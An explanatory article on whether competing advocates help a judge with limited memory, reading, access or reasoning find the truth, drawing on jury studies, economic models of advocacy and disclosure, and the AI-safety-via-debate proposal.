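# Truth-finding by competing advocates when memory or context is limited

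## What does it mean to find the truth through advocates with limited memory?

In a long criminal trial, a jury decides guilt from more testimony than any juror can remember, presented by two opposing sides, the prosecution and the defence. The longest trial in the history of the US state of Georgia was the racketeering case against 28 people whom Atlanta prosecutors tied to the rapper Young Thug. It took 170 days in court, and the state called 177 witnesses over 12 months (Papp and Abusaid, 2025, *Atlanta's YSL racketeering case, by the numbers*). The last two defendants' lawyers called none (ABC News, *Last 2 defendants await their fate as long-running YSL trial ends*), so they made their case to the jury only through cross-examination and argument.

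Even far shorter trials strain jurors' memory. Lorek, Centifanti and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of individual differences on jurors’ note taking during trials*, showed volunteers a 30-minute video of a New Jersey murder trial. An earlier group had picked out 16 pieces of evidence that might sway a verdict, eight pointing to guilt and eight away from it. Straight after the video, the mock jurors recalled an average of 6.3 of the 16 in the first study and 4.7 in the second, although most had taken notes. In the first study, each extra piece of incriminating evidence a juror recalled was associated with roughly double the odds of a guilty verdict. The verdicts may have partly influenced what jurors recalled, since they gave them before writing down what they remembered.

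Courts in the adversarial tradition trust the two sides to make up for such weaknesses. In *Herring v. New York* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court said the premise of American criminal justice is that "partisan advocacy on both sides of a case" is the best way to convict the guilty and free the innocent. That premise may or may not hold. Does hearing the evidence from two opposed partisans help a judge or a group reach a true conclusion when nobody involved can hold, read or process all of it? Economists, philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have all studied versions of this question, but they mean rather different things by "limited".

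### Who argues and who decides

An *advocate* is a participant who chooses what to say to win acceptance for one side. Someone else may have assigned the side, as when a court appoints a defence lawyer, or the advocate may believe in it. A *judge* is a participant who decides between the sides and does not argue. Judges include courtroom judges and juries, as well as volunteers in an experiment and computer programs that apply a fixed rule to a transcript.

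In research on this question, either advocates address a separate judge or the members of a group both argue and decide. A jury trial moves from the first setting to the second when the jurors retire to deliberate. In *Don't forget forgetting*, Singer, Bramson and colleagues (2019) based a model of the second setting on the jury-room scenes of the film *12 Angry Men*. Each simulated member starts with some pieces of information and believes whatever those pieces support on balance. At every step, one randomly chosen member states one piece to all the others. A member who always states the piece that most favours their own current view is an advocate but, unlike a defence lawyer, can change sides halfway through.

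Forgetting also has different effects in the two settings. A lawyer with a file can repeat a point that the judge has forgotten. In a group without files, the speakers are also the listeners, and once the last member who remembers an item forgets it, nobody can bring it back. Real jurors can also misremember. Cullen, Dilevski and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of misinformation presented during jury deliberation on juror memory*, observe that legal systems appear to assume that deliberation improves jurors' memory of a case, but that research gives this assumption little support. They also note that a juror's mistaken detail can pass into other jurors' memories as if a witness had said it.

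Computer scientists applied the separate-judge setting to artificial intelligence. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed *debate*, in which two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge then decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Each system trains to maximise its own chance of winning. Irving and his colleagues, then at OpenAI, hoped that debate would let people supervise systems whose answers they could not check unaided. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they left to be tested by experiment.

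### Four limits

People who speak of a judge's "limited memory" often mean one of four different things.

In some models, the *memory limit* caps how many items a participant can keep. In the runs that Singer and colleagues describe most fully, a member has room for ten pieces of information out of a hundred and must drop one when an eleventh arrives. *The epistemic advantages of representative deliberation* (Berger, Singer and colleagues, 2026) gives its simulated members room for seven, a figure taken from the psychologist George Miller. Other theorists cap the number of internal states, treating the participant as a finite automaton, a machine that is always in one of a fixed list of states and moves between them as signals arrive. A juror with nine such states, running from "almost surely innocent" to "almost surely guilty", would remember none of the testimony, only how likely they currently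 thought guilt was. Both kinds of cap are called *bounded memory*. Taking notes may not lift the limit for humans. In the first study by Lorek and colleagues, note-takers who kept their notes recalled barely more than those whose notes the experimenters took away (20.7 correct details against 19.5, a gap that chance could explain).

The *reading limit* caps how much a participant can read or hear, however good their recall. The McMartin child-abuse case in California produced 63,000 pages of testimony, according to the television network A&E. At two minutes a page, reading it all would take 2,100 hours, about a working year. Irving and colleagues considered even larger material, such as a ten-gigapixel picture of the sky or the whole internet, and proposed letting the advocates reveal small parts of it to the judge. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues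 (2026) define the reading limit precisely. Their measure, *query complexity*, is the number of bits (single zeros and ones) of the question and the transcript that a judge must inspect to decide correctly. They prove that this number can stay very small even for very hard questions. The debate can be as long as the advocates like, because only the bits the judge inspects are counted.

An *access limit* restricts which sources a participant can see, no matter how much time they have or how well they remember. Jurors do not see a police file that neither side puts in evidence, and a judge who may not open a book must depend on what the advocates quote from it. Irving and colleagues point out that two advocates cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. Advocates can help a judge overcome an access limit only if the judge can rely on what they reveal,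 for instance because a verbatim quotation is easy to check.

Finally, a *reasoning limit* restricts how much a participant can work out from the information they have. A novice at the board game Go can see the whole board and remember every stone but still not know which move is best. Once two masters have played the game out, the same novice can count the score, and Irving and colleagues use this example to illustrate how debate helps a judge. The mathematical theory models the judge as an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Advocates have reasoning limits too. The 2018 framework assumed that an honest debater could work through an exponential number of steps, far more than any real machine could for all but short questions. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI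 Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed procedures in which a polynomial number is enough.

A *context window* is the maximum amount of text that a language model can take into account at one time. It imposes a reading limit. If the model has no other store, the window also imposes a memory limit, because text that has dropped out of it no longer affects what the model writes. Software can save notes to a file and load them again later, which lets the model get through more text over a whole task but not consider more at once. Access limits are separate from the window, since an experimenter can withhold a source from a model that has plenty of room for it. The window affects reasoning indirectly, because a model that reasons by writing out its steps uses window space for them.

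### The full-information answer

Any test of a procedure needs a right answer to compare with. Most simulations use the *full-information answer*, the answer that all the evidence taken together supports. Berger and colleagues represent each reason as a number. A positive number favours "yes", a negative one favours "no", and the size is the strength. They give an example with five reasons:

−2 + 0.23 + 0.8 − 8 + 5.2 = −3.77

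The total is negative, so the answer is "no". Someone who forgets only the −8 gets +4.23 and says "yes". Forgetting only the −2 gives −1.77, which still leads to the right answer. The effect of forgetting a reason therefore depends heavily on which reason it is.

The model of Singer and colleagues allows pieces of evidence to support a conclusion together even when none does so alone. The fact that the defendant left home in a blue shirt shows nothing by itself, and neither does the fact that the criminal wore a red one, but together they support innocence. In their worked example, one pair of propositions supports guilt with strength 2, another pair supports guilt with strength 0.5, and a set of three supports innocence with strength 5.5, so a juror who has them all favours innocence by 3. But if the juror forgets the one proposition that occurs only in the set of three, all the support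 for innocence is lost and the juror favours guilt by 2.5.

Such a total counts as the truth partly because a simulated trial has no actual crime that a modeller could check. Singer and colleagues also argue that what all the available information supports is probably true, on a fairly weak assumption against scepticism, roughly that the information as a whole does not mislead. Someone who rejects this argument might still value a belief with so much support because it is justified. Singer and colleagues score members only on which side they end up on, because a member with room for ten items could hardly match the strength of a view based on a hundred.

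The standard for judging a group's answer can include reasons that nobody in the group holds. Berger and colleagues generate 500 reasons and give each of 169 members seven at random, which leaves about 9% of the reasons with no one. A group could therefore pool all its reasons and still get the wrong answer.

The total of the evidence doesn't indicate the truth when the evidence as a whole is misleading. If a witness lies convincingly or the police miss a crucial fingerprint, everything on record may point to an innocent person, and a jury that weighed it all perfectly would convict. Using the total also requires people to agree on what each item is worth. Two jurors who trust the same witness to different degrees have no common total to get right. Berger and colleagues explicitly assume that group members agree on the direction and strength of every reason, that the reasons add up to a total,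 and that members may forget a reason but never distort it.

Criminal law adds a complication, because a jury that finds guilt only somewhat more likely than not must still acquit. A yes-or-no score also doesn't show how close the question was. Berger and colleagues mention a pair of reasons weighing 100 and −100.1, where the answer is "no" but a tiny error in either weight would reverse it. Experiments with human or machine judges can avoid much of this difficulty by asking questions whose answers the experimenter already knows.

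### What advocates leave out and what they keep in

The worry about partisans is that they hide evidence. In the model of Singer and colleagues, a one-sided speaker who has run out of favourable items will state something harmless, or nothing, rather than an item that hurts their own view. The group never hears that item unless someone else holds it and wants it known. If everyone could remember everything, it would be hard to see what a group could gain from members withholding evidence.

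When a judge's memory is limited, some evidence will be left out under any procedure, and advocates influence which evidence is kept. Suppose the judge can hold two of the five reasons above. Six of the ten possible pairs give the right answer, "no", so a judge who received two reasons at random would be right 60% of the time. If two opposing advocates each submit their strongest reason instead, the judge holds 5.2 and −8, which total −2.8, and is right every time.

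A different set of reasons reverses the comparison. Suppose the weights are 3, −1, −1, −1 and −1. They total −1, so the answer is again "no", and a pair drawn by chance is again right six times in ten. The advocates, however, leave the judge with 3 and −1, and the judge says "yes" every time. Picking the strongest item on each side works when the strongest items reflect the balance of the whole, and fails when the truth lies in many small items on one side. (A shrewder judge might wonder why the second advocate had nothing better to offer, and discount accordingly.)

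An advocate can also help a judge who has already heard all the evidence, by reminding the judge of it. In *Herring*, a New York judge sitting without a jury heard a robbery case on a Thursday, a Friday and the following Monday. The judge then refused to hear closing arguments and convicted. The prosecution's only two witnesses had contradicted each other. The complainant said that he and a police officer had come across the defendant together at about 6:45 in the evening, but the officer said that he had left the complainant at about 6:30 and next saw the defendant an hour later. The Supreme Court thought that the judge's memory might well have dimmed over the weekend, and that the defence lawyer could usefully have pointed out the conflict before the verdict.

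Irving and colleagues take selection much further, describing an ideal debate in which the advocates leave nearly all the relevant considerations unsaid. In their example, two systems are asked where to go on holiday, and one answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Neither mentions the beaches or the temperature. The omissions do no harm as long as each side would have raised a better point if it had one, but an advocate who has forgotten the decisive reply cannot make it. Everyone in a group with failing memories can forget a reply in this way. Yet in the simulation by Singer and colleagues, one-sided sharing is the worst way to pool evidence when memory is unlimited and the best when members forget at random.

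## What can a judge with a perfect memory learn from partisans?

A judge who remembers everything still depends on other people to find the evidence and to choose how much of it to show. Partisans might be good at finding evidence and bad at showing it. Economists have separate models for the two jobs, with judges who forget nothing they hear.

### Finding the evidence

Suppose a government must decide whether to raise a ministry's budget, cut it or leave it alone. There may be a good argument for a raise and, independently, a good argument for a cut. If only one turns up, the government should follow it. The budget should stay as it is if neither turns up, or if both do, since they cancel out. The government can hire one investigator to look into both sides, or an advocate for each.

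*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) bases its case for advocates on what the government can pay for. An outsider enforcing a contract can easily check whether the budget went up, but not how hard somebody searched or how good their findings were, so pay has to depend on the decision. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates the model in a form that makes the arithmetic easy. Suppose that looking into one side takes one unit of effort and produces evidence with probability 0.3, because evidence exists half the time and a search finds it 60% of the time, and that nobody can forge or hide evidence.

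A lone investigator who earns a reward w whenever the budget changes, and nothing if it stays the same, has three options:

- Looking into neither side earns 0.
- Looking into one side earns 0.3w − 1 on average.
- Looking into both sides earns 0.42w − 2, because the budget changes only if exactly one search succeeds (2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42).

The second search raises the chance of the reward by only 0.12, because it often destroys the reward that the first search had earned. It is worth its cost only if 0.12w is at least 1, which requires a reward w of at least 8.33. For any reward between 3.33 and 8.33, the investigator searches one side and stops. Also paying the investigator when the budget is unchanged doesn't help, because the investigator can earn that money by doing nothing.

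Suppose two advocates replace the lone investigator, and one earns w only if the budget rises while the other earns w only if it falls. An advocate who searches wins when that search succeeds and the opponent's fails, which happens with probability 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so a reward of 1/0.21, or 4.76, is enough. If a search costs K and succeeds with probability x, the lone investigator needs a reward of K/[x(1 − 2x)] and each advocate needs K/[x(1 − x)]. The gap widens as evidence gets easier to find. At x = 0.4 and K = 1, the rewards are 12.5 and 4.17, and at x = 0.5 or above no reward will make a lone investigator search both sides.

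On average, the government pays the two advocates 2.0 in total, exactly the cost of their searches, and pays the lone investigator 3.5. The advocates cost less because each one's reward is 4.76, compared with 8.33 for the investigator, and the government never pays both at once. This result depends on people caring only about their pay. A civil servant with some professional pride might look into both sides for an ordinary salary, but the model doesn't include such people. Tying pay to the decision may matter less, since the later paper *Partisan Advocates* finds partisans cheaper to hire than impartial agents even when pay can depend on the information they bring.

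Beniers and colleagues found a problem when research takes time. If the case for a raise turns up halfway through, the advocate for cuts can at best achieve an unchanged budget, which pays nothing, so that advocate stops looking. The government can keep the search going by also rewarding both advocates for an unchanged budget, but then they can earn money without searching. With the numbers above and two rounds of searching, each advocate must be paid 5.8 for an unchanged budget and 11.7 for a win, and on average earns about 4.1 more than their search costs.

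The government pays less if the advocates take turns searching. The advocate for a raise goes first, for a reward of 4.76. The government then offers the advocate for cuts 3.33, which it pays for an unchanged budget if the first search found something, or for a cut if it didn't. On average, neither advocate earns more than their costs. But each side gets only one round of searching unless the government is willing to wait longer. Most European governments draw up budgets in roughly this order, with spending ministries bidding before the finance ministry looks for savings.

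The government in these models has to keep at most two findings in mind, so its memory hardly matters.

Shin (1996), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compared an inquisitorial procedure, in which the arbitrator investigates in person, with an adversarial one, in which the two parties make their cases. Shin proved that the adversarial procedure is strictly better even when the arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as the parties.

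In a small example, a disputed fact is equally likely to favour the claimant or the respondent. The claimant knows the fact with probability 90% and the respondent with probability 30%. An arbitrator who investigates alone learns it with probability 60%, the average of the two, and otherwise tosses a coin, so the ruling is wrong 20% of the time. If the parties make their cases instead, each reveals the fact only when it helps them. When neither speaks, the arbitrator should rule for the respondent, because a claimant whom the fact favoured would very probably have known it and said so. That ruling is wrong only when the fact favours a claimant who doesn't know it, which happens 5% of the time.

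If both parties knew the fact with probability 60%, the two procedures would do equally well in this example. Raising one party's chance of knowing the fact from 30% to 60% while the other's stays at 60% leaves the error rate at 20%, and raising it again to 90% cuts the error rate to 5%. Shin reports a similar pattern in the 1997 version of the paper, where improving an interested party's information brings increasing returns and improving the arbitrator's own does not. The arbitrator has to remember who was likely to know what, and treat the better-informed party's silence as evidence.

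### Showing the evidence

The advocates who searched for budget arguments had no reason to hide anything, because each looked only for evidence they wanted to show. A lone investigator who could hide evidence would be worse, because after finding evidence on both sides, they would show only one piece and collect the reward. Litigants have a similar reason to hide evidence that hurts their case.

Whether an advocate gains by hiding evidence depends on what the judge infers from silence. Suppose a court has to estimate what share of a plaintiff's injury a factory caused. The factory has an expert report that puts the share at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, and the court thinks these equally likely. The factory can show the report or withhold it, but can't alter it.

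1. If the court read nothing into silence, it would guess the average, 50%. A factory with a report of 10% or 30% would do better by showing it.
2. Silence therefore means 50%, 70% or 90%, and the court should guess 70%. Now a factory with a report of 50% would rather show it.
3. Silence then means 70% or 90%, and the court should guess 80%. A factory with a report of 70% shows it.
4. Only the factory with the worst report is left, so the court should treat silence as 90%.

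Once the court assumes the worst of a silent party, the factory gains nothing by staying silent, and the court learns the truth without any opposing advocate. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) is one of the original sources of this argument. The court needs almost no memory to learn the truth this way, but it must know that the report exists and which answer the factory wants, be able to check the report, and be free to hold silence against the factory. Courts are not always free to do that. Daughety and Reinganum (1998), in *On the Economics of Trials*, note that the privilege against self-incrimination forbids a court from drawing any inference when a party withholds certain evidence.

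Milgrom and Roberts (1986) found in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* that competition between parties may be unnecessary when the listener is sophisticated and knows the relevant variables and the parties' preferences. Competition matters more for a naive listener, who takes what the parties present at face value and infers nothing from what they leave out. It does not protect such a listener in general, but it can when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

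Parties with opposed interests protect even a naive judge from a wrong answer when both know all the evidence and can freely prove any of it. If the judge is about to settle on an answer other than the full-information one, one party would do better under the full-information answer and can get it by presenting all the evidence. In the earlier example, reasons weighing 3, −1, −1, −1 and −1 misled a judge who could hold only two of them. A judge with room for all five hears the 3 from one advocate and the four −1s from the other, and correctly says "no".

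The judge's memory matters a great deal here. A sceptical judge needs only one inference from silence, but a naive judge must take in and add up every item that either side presents, however many there are.

The advocates must also have opposing interests in whatever information the judge lacks. If two airlines bid for a route and both know that the runway is too short, they will compete on price and comfort, and neither will mention the runway. The two sides in a criminal trial come close to meeting this condition because they want opposite verdicts.

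### Juries that count what they see

Evidence costs money to produce, and jurors have prejudices. Froeb and Kobayashi (1996), in *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, put both into one model and still found that the jury reaches the full-information decision as long as both litigants choose to produce evidence. Botelho (2001), in *Strategic behavior at trial*, describes the set-up as a coin-flipping experiment. The chance of heads, p, is the defendant's true share of liability, which the litigants know and the jury doesn't. Each litigant pays for each toss it makes and shows the jury only the results that help its side, which are heads for the plaintiff and tails for the defendant. The naive jury treats what it sees as a fair sample, and its prejudice works like imaginary tosses it saw before the trial.

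A simplified version shows how the truth gets through. Say the jury starts with a imaginary heads and b imaginary tails, the plaintiff shows H heads and the defendant T tails. The jury's estimate of the defendant's share is then

(a + H) / N, where N = a + H + b + T.

One more head raises the estimate by about (b + T)/N² and costs the plaintiff 1/p tosses on average, because heads are cheap to find only if they are common. One more tail lowers the estimate by about (a + H)/N² and costs the defendant 1/(1 − p) tosses. Each side stops when the next result is no longer worth its cost. If a toss costs them the same and they have the same amount at stake, dividing one stopping condition by the other gives

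(a + H) / (b + T) = p / (1 − p),

and the estimate comes out at exactly p. The prejudice drops out because the side the jury already favours has less reason to keep tossing.

The table gives results, rounded to whole tosses, for a true share of 60% and a stake worth 1,000 times the cost of a toss.

| Jury and litigants | Heads shown | Tails shown | Jury's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-minded jury (1 imaginary head, 1 imaginary tail) | 143 | 95 | 60% |
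| Jury leaning to the plaintiff (20 heads, 2 tails) | 124 | 94 | 60% |
| Jury leaning heavily to the plaintiff (200 heads, 2 tails) | 0 | 81 | 71% |
| Open-minded jury that counts every head twice | 112 | 74 | 75% |
| Open-minded jury, defendant pays half as much per toss | 146 | 195 | 43% |

In the third row the jury is so biased that the plaintiff produces no evidence, so the condition that both sides produce evidence fails. The fourth row illustrates an objection by Farmer and Pecorino, whose work Botelho summarises. They let the jury's bias multiply the evidence instead of adding to it, and found that competing litigants no longer cancel the bias and can make it worse. If a jury counts heads double, each head is more persuasive and the side that needs tails needs them more, so both sides adjust and the distortion remains.

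Real jurors seem at least as likely to have the multiplying kind of prejudice. Someone who distrusts corporate witnesses presumably discounts every one of them, rather than starting the trial with a fixed number of extra points for the plaintiff. So the result is less reassuring about biased juries than it first looks.

This jury needs to remember only two running totals, but it has to hear and count all 238 results in the first row. Other theorists have studied judges who can take in only a few arguments.

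### When one side can afford more

In the last row of the table, only the defendant's cost per toss changes, and the jury's estimate falls from 60% to 43%. The jury doesn't know either side's costs, so it can't correct for them.

Daughety and Reinganum found the same problem in a court that treats the parties with perfect symmetry. In their model of the damages stage of a trial, each side consults experts one at a time, pays for each opinion and presents only its best one. The court awards the average of the two. If opinions are spread evenly over a range of width Δ around the true harm d, and an opinion costs the plaintiff c_P and the defendant c_D, the expected award is

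d + ½[√(Δ·c_D) − √(Δ·c_P)].

Suppose the true harm is $100,000 and expert opinions are spread evenly from $50,000 to $150,000. Each opinion costs the plaintiff $4,000 and the defendant $1,000. The plaintiff keeps looking until an expert says at least $110,000, and presents $130,000 on average. Because opinions cost the defendant less, the defendant holds out for one below $70,000, and presents $60,000 on average. If the court splits the difference, it awards $95,000 on average. With equal costs, it would have awarded the true $100,000 on average.

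The plaintiff loses 5%, which may be less than one would expect when costs differ fourfold. Other asymmetries do harm even when costs are equal. If very high estimates are possible but rare, a high price for expert opinions favours the defendant, because the plaintiff can't afford to search long enough to find such an estimate, and a low price favours the plaintiff. The stakes also differ when a court decides liability before damages. A defendant found liable pays the award plus its own second-stage costs, while the plaintiff collects the award minus its own. The defendant therefore has more to lose than the plaintiff has to gain, and searches harder. With an expected award of $100,000, second-stage costs of $40,000 a side and opinions on liability at $2,000 each, the average assessment in the model is about 47% when true liability is 50%.

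A better memory would not help here, because the court never sees the opinions the parties discarded. Daughety and Reinganum also doubt that taxes or subsidies could put the parties on equal terms, because the court would have to know how many experts each side consulted. They suggest that courts sometimes gather evidence themselves, as they often do in child custody disputes and as some did by appointing a scientific panel to assess the medical evidence on breast implants.

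However, neutral investigation is not clearly better. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) compares an adversarial court, which works from the most favourable piece of evidence on each side, with an idealised neutral investigator who takes the average of a sample, and finds that neither dominates the other. *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting* (Demougin and Deffains, 2008) finds that the adversarial procedure reaches any given level of justice at a lower social cost. But under that procedure, what each party can spend depends mainly on private wealth, which can lead to large inequalities, while under the inquisitorial procedure the state controls the whole budget.

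### When only one side has the evidence

Opposing advocates protect a naive judge if both know everything. If only the factory has the expert report and the plaintiff has never heard of it, the plaintiff's lawyer can't produce it, and the judge decides without it.

A sceptical judge does better, but scepticism loses much of its force once the judge is unsure whether there is a report at all. Go back to the factory, and suppose the court thinks there is only an even chance that it ever commissioned one. A silent factory may now have nothing to show. If factories with reports of 70% and 90% keep quiet, the court should guess about 59% when it hears nothing:

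(0.5 × 50 + 0.1 × 70 + 0.1 × 90) / 0.7 = 58.6

That guess suits both silent factories, so they stay silent, and a factory with a report of 50% still prefers to show it. The factory that caused 90% of the injury pays for only 59%, and an innocent factory that never had a report pays a bit more than it should. The judge's scepticism still leads factories to show the three lower reports.

Courts can reduce this problem by ordering the parties to hand over documents. A perfect memory doesn't help the judge in either case, because the missing report never reaches the courtroom.

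### When nobody can check the claims

All the results so far assume that a party can hold evidence back but can't make it up. If a factory could announce a figure without evidence, every factory would announce 10%, and the step-by-step argument about silence would fail at its first step.

Economists have studied some cases in between. In Emons and Fluet's *Accuracy versus Falsification Costs*, parties can misrepresent evidence at a cost. Each party distorts the evidence less when both testify than when one testifies alone, which favours hearing both. But the arbiter should do so only when testimony costs little, and should hear one party at intermediate costs and neither at high costs. In their *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony*, the parties choose whether to testify, and at most one does. The favoured party testifies when the evidence strongly supports it, and neither testifies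 when the evidence is close to what the arbiter already expected.

More speakers can also make things worse when they can claim anything without penalty. Thordal-Le Quement modelled a listener who pays to consult experts one after another, without knowing which are honest and which are biased towards a higher decision. A biased expert has a reason to imitate an honest one so that the listener stops consulting others. The listener can be worse off when there are more experts, when the experts are more trustworthy, or when consultations are cheaper.

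Sometimes both sides accept all the evidence and argue about what it means. In *Adversarial Decision Making* (Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz, 2016), each party builds its own account of the facts, and the court picks the one that seems more likely. A more extreme account wins less often but brings a larger gain when it does. If the court can't perfectly tell which account fits the evidence better, its decisions favour the party with the less likely and more extreme account. This bias fades as the court gets better at comparing the accounts, or as the amount of evidence grows. A court whose memory is full couldn't benefit from more evidence, because it couldn't take it in.

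### When listeners misjudge silence

A judge can also misread partisans by underestimating how much they leave out. Bowen, Dmitriev and Galperti (2021), in *Learning from Shared News*, studied this among friends who pass news to one another. The truth is either A or B. In each round, every person may receive an item of evidence, which points to the truth with some probability above one half. The paper calls this probability the quality of the information. Nobody can fake an item, but while some friends share whatever they get, others, called dogmatic, share only items that favour one side.

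Bowen and colleagues proved that a listener with one-sided friends still learns the truth in the long run, regardless of who the friends are, if the listener knows exactly how they select what to share. When a friend who shares only evidence for B says nothing today, that friend probably received either no item or one for A, and the listener can adjust for that.

The assumed mistake is mild. The listener knows which friends are dogmatic but underestimates how often friends receive news, and so attributes too much of their silence to a lack of news.

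Suppose the truth is A, each item of evidence is right 60% of the time, and everyone receives an item in 80% of rounds. A friend who shares only evidence for B then speaks in 32% of rounds and is silent in the other 68%. Each item the friend shares shifts the listener's odds towards B by a factor of 1.5, and each silence should shift them towards A by a factor of 1.31. Over 100 typical rounds the silences outweigh the items, and this friend alone moves the odds towards A by a factor of about 190.

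Now suppose the listener thinks friends receive items in only 50% of rounds. Each silence then shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.14, and over the same 100 rounds each friend moves the odds about 49 to 1 towards B. The listener's own items move them about 660 to 1 the other way. Two such friends outweigh the listener's own items, and as the rounds go on the listener becomes certain of B. If items are right 70% of the time instead of 60%, the same listener with the same two friends learns the truth.

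Guessing 50% when the true rate is 80% is a big mistake, but much smaller mistakes can also lead people to the wrong belief. Bowen and colleagues simulated two people, Alice and Bob, who underestimate the rate at which friends receive news by a tenth. Each has 16 friends who share everything and 40 dogmatic ones. Of Alice's dogmatic friends, 24 share only evidence for A and 16 share only evidence for B, and Bob has the reverse. The truth is A. In 10,000 runs of 300 rounds each, Alice's belief typically moved to A and Bob's drifted towards B. When the simulation gave them the correct rate, both learned the truth. Bowen and colleagues chose a quality of information low enough for Bob to go wrong, so the simulation shows that this can happen but not how often it does.

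Laboratory evidence suggests that people do make this kind of mistake and that it is hard to train them out of it. Bowen and colleagues cite an experiment by Enke, who told participants exactly how the information they saw had been selected. Many still took it largely at face value, and reminding them of the selection reduced the error but did not eliminate it. In an experiment by Jin and others, people still trusted silence too much after many rounds of feedback and after taking the other role themselves.

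A listener who misjudges silence still learns the truth in the long run if they have equally many dogmatic friends on each side, because the errors cancel, however poor the quality of the items. This is some support for giving each side an equal number of advocates. After a single round, though, such a listener still tends to drift towards whatever they already thought more likely, because the side that seems likelier beforehand tends to have more items to share and the listener doesn't fully discount the other side's silence. A trial is a short run, with no further rounds to correct this error.

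The listener in this model updates on every item and every silence and forgets nothing, but can still do better with less information. Bowen and colleagues suggest a news service that collects an odd number of items and reports only which side most of them favour. If each item is right 60% of the time, a report on three items is right 64.8% of the time. If such reports replaced the single items and arrived just as often, the listener with the two friends who share only evidence for B would learn that the truth is A.

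## What changes when the judge can take in only a few arguments?

The jury that counts coin tosses must take in 238 results to reach the right figure. A judge with time for only two arguments can't do that, but can still choose who speaks and set the rule for winning.

### Five reports and time for two

*Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) works out the best procedures for a very small case. In one illustration, two friends argue about which of two television channels, A or B, is better on weekdays, and a third friend judges. An expert has written a report on each weekday, naming the better channel that day. The reports count equally, so the better channel overall is the one that wins at least three days. Both advocates know all five reports, and the judge knows none. An advocate can show a report that favours their own channel but can't forge one. The 32 possible combinations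 of reports are equally likely.

With no advocates, the judge could open any two reports and toss a coin if they disagreed. This picks the wrong channel in 10 of the 32 cases on average. Adding the two friends can make the result worse. If each friend shows one report and the judge only counts them, the score is one each unless a channel has won all five days. So the judge tosses a coin in 30 cases and gets about 15 wrong.

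The friends help only when the judge uses a cleverer rule for deciding who has won. Glazer and Rubinstein proved how few mistakes the best possible rule makes in each of three procedures.

| Procedure | Cases wrong, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| No advocates, judge opens any two reports | 10 |
| Each advocate shows one report, judge counts them | 15 |
| One advocate shows two reports, best rule | 4 |
| Both advocates show one report at the same time, best rule | 5 |
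| One advocate shows a report and the other replies with one, best rule | 3 |

Suppose only A's advocate speaks. If any two reports were enough to win, A would win wrongly in all ten cases where it has exactly two good days. The best rule splits the week into Monday to Wednesday and Thursday to Friday, and requires two reports from the same part. If A has three or more good days, at least two of them fall in the same part, so A never loses when it should win. A wins wrongly only in the four cases where it has exactly two good days and both fall in the same part.

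When both advocates show a report at the same time, neither can respond to the other's choice. Under one of the best rules, the weekdays form a circle and B wins if its day is next to A's. In ten of the cases, the advocates then do best by choosing at random, as in rock paper scissors, and the right channel wins only half the time.

Speaking in turn does better because the second advocate can aim at what the first one showed. This rule gets only three cases wrong:

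| A's advocate shows | B wins only by replying with |
|---|---|
| Monday | Tuesday |
| Tuesday | Wednesday or Friday |
| Wednesday | Thursday |
| Thursday | Tuesday or Friday |
| Friday | Monday or Thursday |

A wrongly wins if its only good days are Monday and Tuesday, or Wednesday and Thursday. It wrongly loses if its good days are Monday, Wednesday and Friday, because B has a winning reply to each of those days.

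### What a reply gives away

Suppose A's advocate shows Monday and B's advocate replies with Wednesday. Each side has now shown one day in its favour. B's advocate knew that showing Tuesday would have won if Tuesday favoured B, so the judge can infer from the choice of Wednesday that Tuesday favours A. A then has two days and needs only one of Thursday and Friday, which it gets three times out of four. The judge is therefore right to choose A.

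Replying with Thursday would be worse for B. If an advocate with no winning reply always shows the earliest day available, the judge can infer from Thursday that Tuesday and Wednesday both went to A, which decides the case for A. The sceptical court reasoned in the same way when it assumed the worst of a silent factory, but here the judge draws the inference from what an advocate says.

Under this rule, neither Monday nor Wednesday answers the other. Glazer and Rubinstein proved that every optimal rule for this problem contains such a pair. So the strength of a reply depends on what it replies to, even when all the reports are independent and equally good.

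People's intuitions seem to roughly agree. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students which report they would use to answer one about Tuesday when the reports for Wednesday and Thursday both supported their side. About 69% chose Wednesday. Another 38 students had to answer evidence that education had got worse in Bangkok by showing that it had improved in one of four other capitals. Half chose Manila, the nearest, and no other city got more than 21%. Answering with Brussels may suggest that education got worse in Manila too. Glazer and Rubinstein regard these small surveys as only suggestive.

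Nobody could apply the rule with three mistakes without a copy of the table. Under a rule simple enough to state in words, such as "answer a day in the first part of the week with another day in the first part", two advocates speaking in turn get 7 cases wrong. A single advocate who must show two reports from the same part still gets only 4 wrong. Opposing advocates therefore have the advantage here only if everyone involved can follow a fairly odd rule.

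A different kind of debate never leads the judge to the wrong answer. A's advocate names three days and claims that A won them, without showing any reports, and B wins only by showing that one of the three claims is false. If A won three days, A's advocate can name them and B's advocate has nothing to show. If A won fewer, any list of three contains a false claim. The judge hears a claim about three reports and looks at one at most. The procedure works only if B's advocate knows all five reports and the judge can trust the one that B produces. Computer scientists have built on the same idea to prove how little of a debate a judge needs to read.

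### One check and one speaker

A judge who hears only one advocate can also do better by letting that advocate influence which facts to check. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004), the judge can check only one fact. One example is an employer who has time to phone only one of a job applicant's two previous employers.

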